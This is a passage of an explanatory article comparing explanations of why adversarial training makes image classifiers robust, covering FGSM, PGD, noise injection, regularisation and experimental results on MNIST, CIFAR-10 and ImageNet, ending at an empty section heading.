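# Why adversarial training improves robustness: label requests, noise injection or regularisation

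## What is adversarial training, and what explanations compete?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, keep the right answer when somebody alters the input slightly to cause a mistake. Ordinary training fits a model to a set of labelled images. Adversarial training first changes each image by a small amount, in whatever way most raises the model's current error, and then fits the model to the changed image under the original label. It is the most studied defence against such attacks, and it works up to a point, but there are several explanations of why. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) made the method fast enough for general use. In a few paragraphs, the paper described it as a game, a bound on the loss under random noise, a form of active learning, a search for hard examples and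 a regulariser (roughly, something that reduces overfitting). These descriptions do not all lead to the same predictions, so experiments can distinguish between some of them.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term *adversarial example* in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign $x+r$ to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered version that a person could hardly tell from the original. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda from Goodfellow and colleagues, which the image network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of at most 0.007 to each input value, about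 the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

An attack needs a stated limit, or the attacker could simply swap the picture for another one. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, and it means nothing until one also says how to measure the size of a change. The usual measures are the $p$-norms,

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |r_k|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

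where $r_k$ is the change to the $k$-th pixel value. With $p=1$ this adds up the absolute changes, and with $p=2$ it gives ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows without limit it turns into the max norm, written $\|r\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single value.

The choice of norm affects which changes are allowed. MNIST, a standard data set of handwritten digits, contains grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 produces a change with max norm 0.1, Euclidean length 2.8 and L1 norm 78.4. Shifting just one pixel by 0.9 produces a change that measures 0.9 in all three norms. A max-norm budget of 0.1 permits only the first change, while a Euclidean budget of 1 permits only the second. The inputs that a budget permits form the *ball* around the clean image, although under the max norm its shape is a box. Most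 work on adversarial training uses the max norm.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right when an attacker may move each image anywhere inside its ball. Robust accuracy is hard to measure because existing attacks only approximate the worst perturbation, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out. Published robust accuracies are therefore optimistic, and a better attack can lower them.

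### The objective, and one step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ small over images $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

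The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ that most increases the loss for the present weights. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss, which is the outer minimisation. If the solution has a loss near zero, no permitted attack fools the network on typical inputs, because the loss is small everywhere in the ball. This min-max form predates adversarial training by decades, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

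In practice one step of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search the ball around each image for a change that raises the loss.
3. Give each altered image the label of the clean image it came from.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

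The procedure then discards the altered images. When the same clean image comes up again, the weights have changed, so the search starts from scratch against the updated network. Nobody checks what the altered images show. The procedure uses the copied label $y$ twice, since step 2 also uses it to decide which change counts as damaging.

Step 4 needs justification, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights but the update treats it as a constant. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. For continuously differentiable functions, the gradient taken at an inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. These assumptions fail in practice, because the units of real networks are not continuously differentiable and the search finds only approximate maxima. The justification therefore rests partly on their experiments,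 in which the adversarial loss fell steadily throughout training.

Some versions train on clean images as well as adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised $\alpha L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. They set $\alpha=0.5$ as a first guess and never tuned it.

### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

Everything in this procedure except step 2 is routine, and the history of the method is largely a history of that step. Szegedy and colleagues used a slow general-purpose optimiser for each image, which made large experiments impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation. Suppose that the loss is roughly linear near $x$, with input gradient $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$. A change $\delta$ then raises the loss by about $\sum_k g_k\delta_k$. Under a max-norm budget each $\delta_k$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ in size, so the best choice is to push every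 pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient entry:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Under the linear approximation, it raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_k|g_k|$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. (Mathematicians call the L1 norm the *dual* of the max norm for this reason.) Because the effects of the changes add up, tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect. If a linear score has 784 weights of average size 0.05, a change of 0.1 per pixel can move the score by $0.1\times0.05\times784\approx3.9$. With more pixels, the same change per pixel can move the score further.

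FGSM needs only one extra gradient computation per image, so it could run inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.25$. After adversarial training, the error fell to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and obtained robustness to single-step attacks. They also found that some of their networks did better on adversarial examples than on clean images, an effect they named *label leaking*. The attack computes its perturbation from the true label, and a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. When this happens, high accuracy against the attack used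 in training is not evidence of robustness.

Mądry and colleagues changed the attack. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and corrects itself after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size well below $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the ball, which under the max norm clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The first point $x^0$ is chosen at random inside the ball. For CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

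Any such search might get stuck, because the loss inside the ball has many separate peaks. A network could look safe only because the attack kept climbing a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places, but the final losses were tightly bunched, without outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack will find a point with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledge that an isolated point with higher loss could still exist.

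The change of attack made a large difference to the trained networks. At the larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD whatever. They had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Networks trained on PGD examples held up against a range of attacks:

| Data set and max-norm budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest direct attack tried |
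|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training.

PGD has been the standard choice for step 2 ever since, but the usual complaint is that it takes too much computation, since seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to every weight update. Much later work has therefore tried to make single-step attacks work. The main obstacle is *catastrophic overfitting*, which *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes as the loss of almost all robustness to stronger attacks in a network trained from scratch with FGSM. Starting the single step from a random point can avoid this, but *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*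 (2026) still lists catastrophic overfitting as a risk for many of the fast methods.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under a standard combination of four attacks. On average, clean accuracy for the CIFAR-10 models at that budget is still 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

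### The readings from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues first circulated their paper in December 2014, before PGD training existed. They interpret the method only briefly, and each of their interpretations needs some explanation.

Adversarial training can be described as a **game** in which one player picks the weights to make the loss small, and the other sees the weights and picks perturbations to make it large. This mostly restates the min-max objective, but it does imply that what the network learns to withstand should depend on how well the second player plays. That fits the failure of FGSM-trained networks against PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that in their version of the game, the first player can't anticipate how the second will react. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight updates carry no information about how the attack would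 change in response. They tried smoother perturbations that avoid this problem, such as small rotations of the input towards the gradient, but the benefit was weaker.

**An upper bound on the loss under noise.** *Noise injection* is an older technique. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, describes it as adding a random vector to each input before the network sees it, with a fresh vector every time the input comes round. The noise takes no account of the model. If each pixel's noise is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, then

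$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim U(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Every noise vector lies inside the ball, so the average loss under noise cannot exceed the maximum loss in the ball. Adversarial training lowers that maximum, which lowers the upper bound on the average.

A network with a low adversarial loss must also have a low loss under noise, but a network can do well on average over the ball and very badly at a few points in it. If the loss is exactly linear in the ball, positive and negative noise cancel, so the left-hand side of the inequality equals the clean loss, while the right-hand side exceeds it by $\varepsilon\sum_k|g_k|$. The inequality holds for the true maximum, and a single FGSM step may fall well short of that where the loss curves.

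If adversarial training works because it is a thorough form of noise injection, random noise of the same size should give a good part of the benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues did not expect it to, and the networks they trained on random noise as a control stayed highly vulnerable.

**Hard example mining.** They explained the difference by saying that adversarial training picks out, from all the noisy versions of an image, the ones that "strongly resist classification". Szegedy and colleagues had already compared it to *hard-negative mining*, a computer vision method that finds the training examples to which the model gives too low a probability, then trains again with more weight on them. If this explanation is right, the noise and the attack draw on the same set of candidate inputs, and the attack's whole advantage comes from how it selects among them. A crude selection, such as keeping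 the worst of many random draws, should then recover some of that advantage.

**Active learning.** In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, and an outside source, usually a person, labels them. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the benefit with 400 points from two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached 70% accuracy, while one trained on 30 labels chosen near its decision boundary reached 90%. The learner usually picks from a stock of real examples. When it constructs the example itself, the request is called a *membership query*. Settles describes an experiment that used such queries for handwritten characters, in which many of the constructed images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol, so people could not label them.

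An adversarial example is also an input that the procedure constructs from the model's own weaknesses, and Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the model "is able to request labels on new points". They replaced the human labeler with a "heuristic labeler", a rule that copies the label of the nearby clean image. If the method works because it requests labels, then correct labels at new points should help and wrongly copied ones should do harm.

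**Regularisation** adds a penalty to the error that training minimises. Bishop gives the standard form as $E+\lambda\Omega$, where $E$ is the error, the penalty $\Omega$ is large for models one has reason to distrust, such as those whose output changes abruptly, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The aim is usually better results on new data, which is what Goodfellow and colleagues meant when they called adversarial training "an effective regularizer". On MNIST, it cut the clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84% in a network that also used dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off units during training. Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out that for logistic regression, the simplest case, adversarial training somewhat resembles a penalty on the size of the weights, though with important differences.

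Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the regularisation explanation now has to account for robust accuracy instead. Under this explanation, the attack would be an indirect way of penalising something, perhaps large weights or large input gradients, and one could apply the same penalty directly.

A later explanation concerns which features the network uses. An image contains many features that help predict its class, but a small perturbation can make some of them misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that under robust training a feature must stay predictive after the allowed perturbation, not just on the original data.

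### Overlaps, and what each explanation predicts

These explanations are not strict rivals. Bishop proved that two of them can coincide. For a network trained on squared error with small noise of variance $\eta^2$ on each input, minimising the noisy error is equivalent, up to terms of order $\eta^2$, to minimising the clean error plus

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{k,i}\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big],$$

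where $y_k$ is the network's $k$-th output and $x_i$ its $i$-th input. Small noise, in other words, *is* a penalty on the slopes of the network. FGSM has a similar double character, since the amount by which it raises a linear loss is itself a cost on input gradients. And the feature explanation is compatible with any of the others, because a penalty or a supply of hard examples might be the very thing that makes a network drop its fragile features. An experiment that favours one explanation therefore need not count against the rest. The useful experiments are those that remove or replace one ingredient of the method, where the predictions differ:

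| Explanation | What does the work | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Game | The strength of the attack during training | Training against a weak attack leaves the network open to stronger ones |
| Noise | Training points spread through the ball | Random noise of the same size also gives robustness |
| Hard example mining | Selection of the noisy inputs with the highest loss | Keeping the worst of many random draws beats a single draw |
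| Label requests | Information in the labels at new points | New and correct labels help; wrong copied labels hurt |
| Penalty | A cost on weights or input gradients | A suitable penalty can replace the attack |
| Features | Loss of features that small changes overturn | Robust and ordinary networks rely on different features of the same images |

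## Does training on random noise of the same size work as well?

Random noise can be generated without running an attack, but in a 2014 control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on it gave almost none of the benefit of adversarial training. Later work explains most of that failure with fairly simple geometry. It also found cases where noise helps, so whether noise works depends on what kind of improvement one measures.

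### The 2014 control

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST with two kinds of noise in place of the attack. One network saw images with either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added to each pixel at random. For the other, they drew each pixel's change uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. They then attacked both with FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.25$, the same test that they had given the ordinary and the adversarially trained network:

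| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random $\pm\varepsilon$ on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The $\pm\varepsilon$ network is the more informative control. FGSM also moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ (wherever the gradient isn't zero), so this noise has the same size as the attack in every norm. The two perturbations differ only in their 784 signs, and choosing the signs with FGSM rather than at random reduced the error from 86.2% to 17.9%.

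The experiment covers one data set, one type of network and one attack, FGSM, which was also used for the adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues later found that the accuracy of FGSM-trained networks can collapse under PGD, so the 17.9% probably makes adversarial training look more effective than it is. This doesn't strengthen the case for noise, because the noise-trained networks failed even against FGSM, the weaker attack. The three-point gain from $\pm\varepsilon$ noise may be due to chance, as the paper reports only one result for each control.

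### A linear score under attack and under noise

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the result by noting that zero-mean noise has, on average, no effect along any fixed direction. In many cases the noise even lowers the loss, so the network trains on an easier image than the clean one. For a linear score, one can calculate the gap between the effects of random noise and an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

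Suppose a classifier compares a score $s=\sum_k w_k x_k$ with a threshold. As in the FGSM calculation, the attack moves the score by $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the score's gradient, which here is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

With random signs, the contributions of the pixels mostly cancel. The average shift is zero. The variances add up to $\varepsilon^2\sum_k w_k^2$, so the shift has a standard deviation of

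$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k w_k^2} = \varepsilon\|w\|_2 .$$

If all 784 weights have the same size $m$, the attacker moves the score by $784\,\varepsilon m$, while a typical random shift is $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon m = 28\,\varepsilon m$, so the attack is 28 times as strong as noise of the same size. With $m=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the attack moves the score by 9.8 and the noise moves it by about 0.35, half the time in the harmless direction. To do half as much damage as the attack, the noise would have to land 14 standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability below $10^{-42}$. Uniform noise is weaker still, because its variance is a third as large.

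The factor of 28 is the largest possible for 784 pixels, because the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is at most the square root of the number of inputs. That maximum is 55 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, and 388 for ImageNet pictures at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The ratio is smaller if most of the weight is on a few pixels. If all of it is on one pixel, the ratio is 1 and half of the random draws are as bad as the attack.

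### Noise as a penalty on slopes

Noise still affects a network even if its first-order effect averages out. For small noise, the remaining effect amounts to a penalty on the network's slopes, as Bishop proved in 1995.

The derivation starts by expanding the network's output in powers of the noise. The terms proportional to the noise average to zero because the noise has zero mean. The two second-order terms that remain are the squared slopes of the outputs and the curvature of each output multiplied by the gap between that output and its target. Bishop then shows that the curvature term drops out at the minimum, leaving only the squared slopes. There the network's output equals the average target for each input, up to a correction of order $\eta^2$, the noise variance, so the gaps between output and target cancel. The argument requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough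 to fit those averages.

For classifiers, which usually train on a cross-entropy loss, he derived a version with an extra factor:

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{k,i}\frac{1}{y_k(1-y_k)}\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

In logistic regression there is one output $y$, a probability, and its slope with respect to input $i$ is $y(1-y)w_i$. Put that into the formula and the penalty becomes

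$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[y(1-y)\big]\,\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

which is ordinary weight decay, a cost on the squared weights, except that inputs on which the model is unsure count for more.

The noise penalty is very small compared with the effect of an attack. With the same 784 weights of 0.05, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an image whose correct class the model gives 90% probability, random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise raises the expected loss by about 0.0009. The worst perturbation raises it from 0.105 to 1.89, an increase about two thousand times as large. Part of the difference arises because the noise penalty is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, while the attack's shift of the score is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The rest arises because a random vector spreads evenly over all $n$ input dimensions, so on average only $1/n$ of its squared length lies along the direction in which the model is steepest.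 An attack under a Euclidean budget would put its whole length there.

So noise is a regulariser that averages over directions. That can be enough for Bishop's purpose, better accuracy on new data from the same source. He describes the noise as smearing out each data point, which makes it hard for the network to fit individual points exactly. But an attacker needs only one steep direction, and the average steepness over thousands of directions can be small even when one of them is very steep.

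The noise in the 2014 control was too large for this theorem to describe accurately, since $\pm0.25$ on each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 7. But the comparison of $\|w\|_1$ with $\|w\|_2$ doesn't depend on the noise being small.

### How rarely noise crosses a nearby boundary

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured how far an image must be moved in a random direction before its predicted class changes. For linear classifiers with $d$ inputs, they proved that this distance is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat, and found that their estimates fitted deep networks well.

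Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, fixed the size of the noise instead and asked for the probability of an error. Suppose a flat decision boundary passes at distance $r$ from an image, and draw a random point from the Euclidean ball of radius $R$ around the image, with $R\ge r$. Then

$$P(\text{the point lies across the boundary}) \;\le\; \frac12\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\Big)^{n/2},$$

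where $n$ is the number of input values. The probability is low because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the one that leads straight to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $n=3072$, the bound works out as follows:

| Radius of the noise, as a multiple of the distance to the boundary | Upper bound on the chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 2 | about $10^{-192}$ |
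| 5 | about $3\times10^{-28}$ |
| 10 | about $10^{-7}$ |
| 50 | 0.27 |

Noise can therefore be several times larger than a successful attack and still almost never cause an error. Errors become common once the noise is close to $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the attack, which is about 55 times here.

Sutton and colleagues tested this by splitting CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and training a small convolutional network on each pair. They attacked each correctly classified image by moving it along its loss gradient, up to a Euclidean length of 5, and recorded the shortest move that changed the answer. Around each successfully attacked image, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls up to ten times as large as the attack. They counted the image as susceptible to noise if even one of the 2,000 changed the answer. For the typical pair, the attack succeeded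 on 90% of the test images. Among those images, 0.17% were susceptible to noise of twice the attack's size, 2.6% to noise of five times its size, and 41% to noise of ten times its size.

That last number is far higher than a flat boundary would allow, since 2,000 draws with a chance of $10^{-7}$ each would almost never produce an error. Part of the reason may be that the attack searched only along one gradient, so it could have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were two thirds of the one it found, the bound would allow about one crossing in 2,000 draws. Curved boundaries may also contribute. Even at this size, most draws caused no error. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error, and for one picture of an aeroplane only 4 did.

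The pattern is clearer on ImageNet, as expected with about fifty times as many input values. The gradient attack fooled ResNet50, a standard pretrained network, on 94.2% of the images it had classified correctly. Random noise ten times as large fooled it at least once in 2,000 tries on only 2.5% of the attackable images.

In theory, the gap between noise and attack depends on typical images keeping some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also analysed a model in which the two classes touch. In that model, the chance that noise changes the label stays above a fixed positive level regardless of the number of dimensions.

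Rare crossings make noise a poor way of finding adversarial examples. Whether it makes a poor training method is a separate question, and Sutton and colleagues tested that too. They retrained networks for nine of the CIFAR-10 pairs, adding fresh uniform noise to every image each time it came round. Averaged over the nine pairs, the results on test images were:

| Largest noise on each pixel value | Clean accuracy | Images open to attack | Mean length of the shortest successful attack |
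|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the strongest noise is very large, and even the weakest is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255. Training with noise at any of these strengths did not make the networks less vulnerable to attack on average, and it lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Noise drawn from a Euclidean ball instead of a box gave similar results.

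The third column can miss smaller gains, however, because it counts an image as open to attack if any move up to length 5 succeeds. Such a move can change every pixel value by 0.09, roughly three times the usual budget, so a network could become much safer within the usual budget and still score badly. The last column can show smaller gains. Mild noise seems to have brought the boundary closer, and only the strongest noise left it slightly farther away than ordinary training did. Sutton and colleagues suspect that even the increase in distance with stronger noise is partly an artefact. They attack only correctly classified images, which excludes many of the images closest to a less accurate network's boundary because the network already misclassifies them.

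### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) seems to reach the opposite view. It argues that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are signs of the same problem, so anything that reduces one ought to reduce the other.

Their argument starts from the *error set*, the set of all inputs on which the classifier is wrong. Near a given image, suppose that this set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is itself a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the boundary is at distance $d$, the error rate in noise is $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$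 is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Turned around, this gives the distance to the nearest error from the error rate alone:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23 from the original image, whatever the number of dimensions. The typical distance to a noisy image, however, grows with dimension. In three dimensions it is about 0.17, which is closer than the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions it is 5.54, so a 1% error rate on noisy images implies an adversarial example more than twenty times closer. On this argument, small adversarial perturbations need no special explanation, because any roughly linear classifier that sometimes fails in noise will have them.

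To test whether real networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level that gave each test image a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the closest error PGD could find. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the two quantities closely followed the half-space formula. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most. Its boundary was farther away than its performance in noise would predict, so adversarial training had done more than improve its behaviour in noise.

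The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for any shape of error set. If a share $\mu < 1/2$ of an image's noisy versions cause errors, then at least half of all its noisy versions lie within distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The bound applies to attacks that start from noisy images, so it doesn't guarantee an adversarial example near the clean image.

If errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are closely linked, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise on a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When training on noise, they picked a new standard deviation $\sigma$ between zero and a fixed maximum for each image.

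| Training | Average accuracy over the corruptions | Shot noise | Lowered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 41.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by more than twenty points, although the network had never trained on random noise. Training on random noise also improved accuracy under attack, but Ford and colleagues call the improvement moderate, and adversarial training improved it more. Both methods made the networks much worse at classifying pictures with lowered contrast.

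*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) also found, on CIFAR-10, that a little noise in training protects against noise in testing. Adding noise to as little as 5% of the training data substantially reduced the loss on noisy test images, whereas training on very strong noise gave a higher loss. These results don't show how well the models would withstand an adversarial attack.

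MNIST doesn't fit the half-space account. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was less accurate in noise than an ordinarily trained one. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, against 96.9% for ordinary training, and 27.5% under pepper noise, against 81.4%. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can remove small changes by rounding each pixel towards whichever is nearer, and this one seems to have learned to do that. Rounding doesn't help when noise pushes a pixel past the threshold.

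This is consistent with the inequality that makes the adversarial loss an upper bound on the loss under noise, because the inequality covers only noise that stays inside the ball. The network was trained with a budget of 0.3, and Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ changes about a third of the pixels by more than that.

### How large the noise would have to be

Sutton and colleagues call noise inefficient for removing adversarial examples, while Ford and colleagues recommend working on noise and adversarial examples together. Both use the same flat boundary and their formulas are compatible, so they disagree less than they seem to. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the half-space formula gives an error rate of about 1.5 in 100 million, below the bound of $10^{-7}$. At 24 times the distance, as in the example with $\sigma=0.1$, the error rate is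 1% and the bound is about 3%. Sutton and colleagues mostly tested noise too short to reach the boundary, while Ford and colleagues chose noise long enough to produce errors. If the noise has a fixed size per pixel, its Euclidean length grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so in high dimensions the noise can be very long without being large on any one pixel.

The half-space formula also suggests why training on noise brings only moderate gains. With $\sigma=0.1$, the distance to the boundary depends on the error rate in noise like this:

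| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Making errors in noise ten thousand times rarer only about doubles the distance to the boundary, and a training run has few chances to encounter such rare errors. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data, so each image appeared in 200 noisy versions. Training can still move a boundary that no sample has crossed, because the loss also penalises correct answers that lack confidence, but this effect weakens as confidence grows. Ford and colleagues also found that low error in noise is hard to achieve on new images. A network trained at $\sigma=0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images.

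Using larger noise soon becomes impractical under a max-norm budget. Consider a linear classifier with equal weights on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. To withstand a max-norm attack of 8/255, it must keep its boundary at a Euclidean distance of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. If noise training reduces the error rate to 1%, then by the formula the noise must have $\sigma\approx0.75$ for the boundary to be that far away. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, noise this large obscures the picture. The same calculation for MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.25$ gives $\sigma\approx3$, or twelve times the budget. Equal weights are the worst case, and real networks may need less noise, but the calculation fits the experiments, in which noise of the attack's own size per pixel had almost no effect and much larger noise greatly reduced accuracy.

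Noise is more practical when the perturbation budget is Euclidean. Under the same assumptions, noise with $\sigma\approx0.21$ would be enough to put the boundary at a distance of 0.5. Noise of that size is strong but leaves most photographs recognisable. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, obtains its guarantees in this Euclidean setting.

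The geometry supports a weak version of the noise explanation, in which training on noise can push the decision boundary in the right direction and adversarial training can improve accuracy on noisy inputs. The strong version, that the attack is only a convenient way of supplying noise, is wrong for high-dimensional inputs, because the attack moves the model's output much further than a random vector of the same size does.

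### Noise with a chosen shape

If direction is the problem, the noise could stay random but favour the directions that attacks use. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) did this inside the network in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small grey pictures of clothes. They then attacked the training images, recorded how the activations in the second convolutional layer changed, and computed the covariance of those changes, a table of how much each unit varies and which units vary together. Finally, they injected Gaussian noise with that covariance into the layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

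For comparison, they also injected noise that kept each unit's variance but ignored the correlations, and noise of equal strength in all units. The total variance was the same each time, so only the shape differed. The table gives accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.16$ under PGD and under AutoPGD, a version that sets its own step size:

| Noise in the layer | AutoPGD | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 33% | 35% |
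| Separate variance for each unit | 8% | 13% |
| Equal in all units | 4% | 9% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The shape of the noise made a large difference at this budget, but shaped noise still fell short of adversarial training. Against PGD at $\varepsilon=0.1$, it reached 57% accuracy, compared with 74% for adversarial training. The comparison isn't quite even, because adversarial training could adjust every layer, while the noise method froze the early ones.

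Noise shaped by attacks on the same network depends on the model, so its success is little evidence that plain noise injection works. Preble and colleagues also computed the covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise added, without any attack. Against AutoPGD, this gave 69% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.04$, compared with 72% for the covariance from attacks, but at $\varepsilon=0.18$ it did better, with 33% compared with 25%. Apparently the early layers stretch plain noise along some of the directions that attacks exploit. At low and medium budgets, however, adding Gaussian noise to the input generally protected better than the shaped noise did, and stronger noise of any shape reduced accuracy on clean images.

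Noise can also help adversarial training. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) puts Gaussian noise and an image filter in front of the network, then trains it adversarially. The combination reached 0.6% higher robust accuracy than the previous best method while using about 35% of its training computation. The filter contributes to the gain too, and the training still includes the attack.

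### Where noise does replace the search

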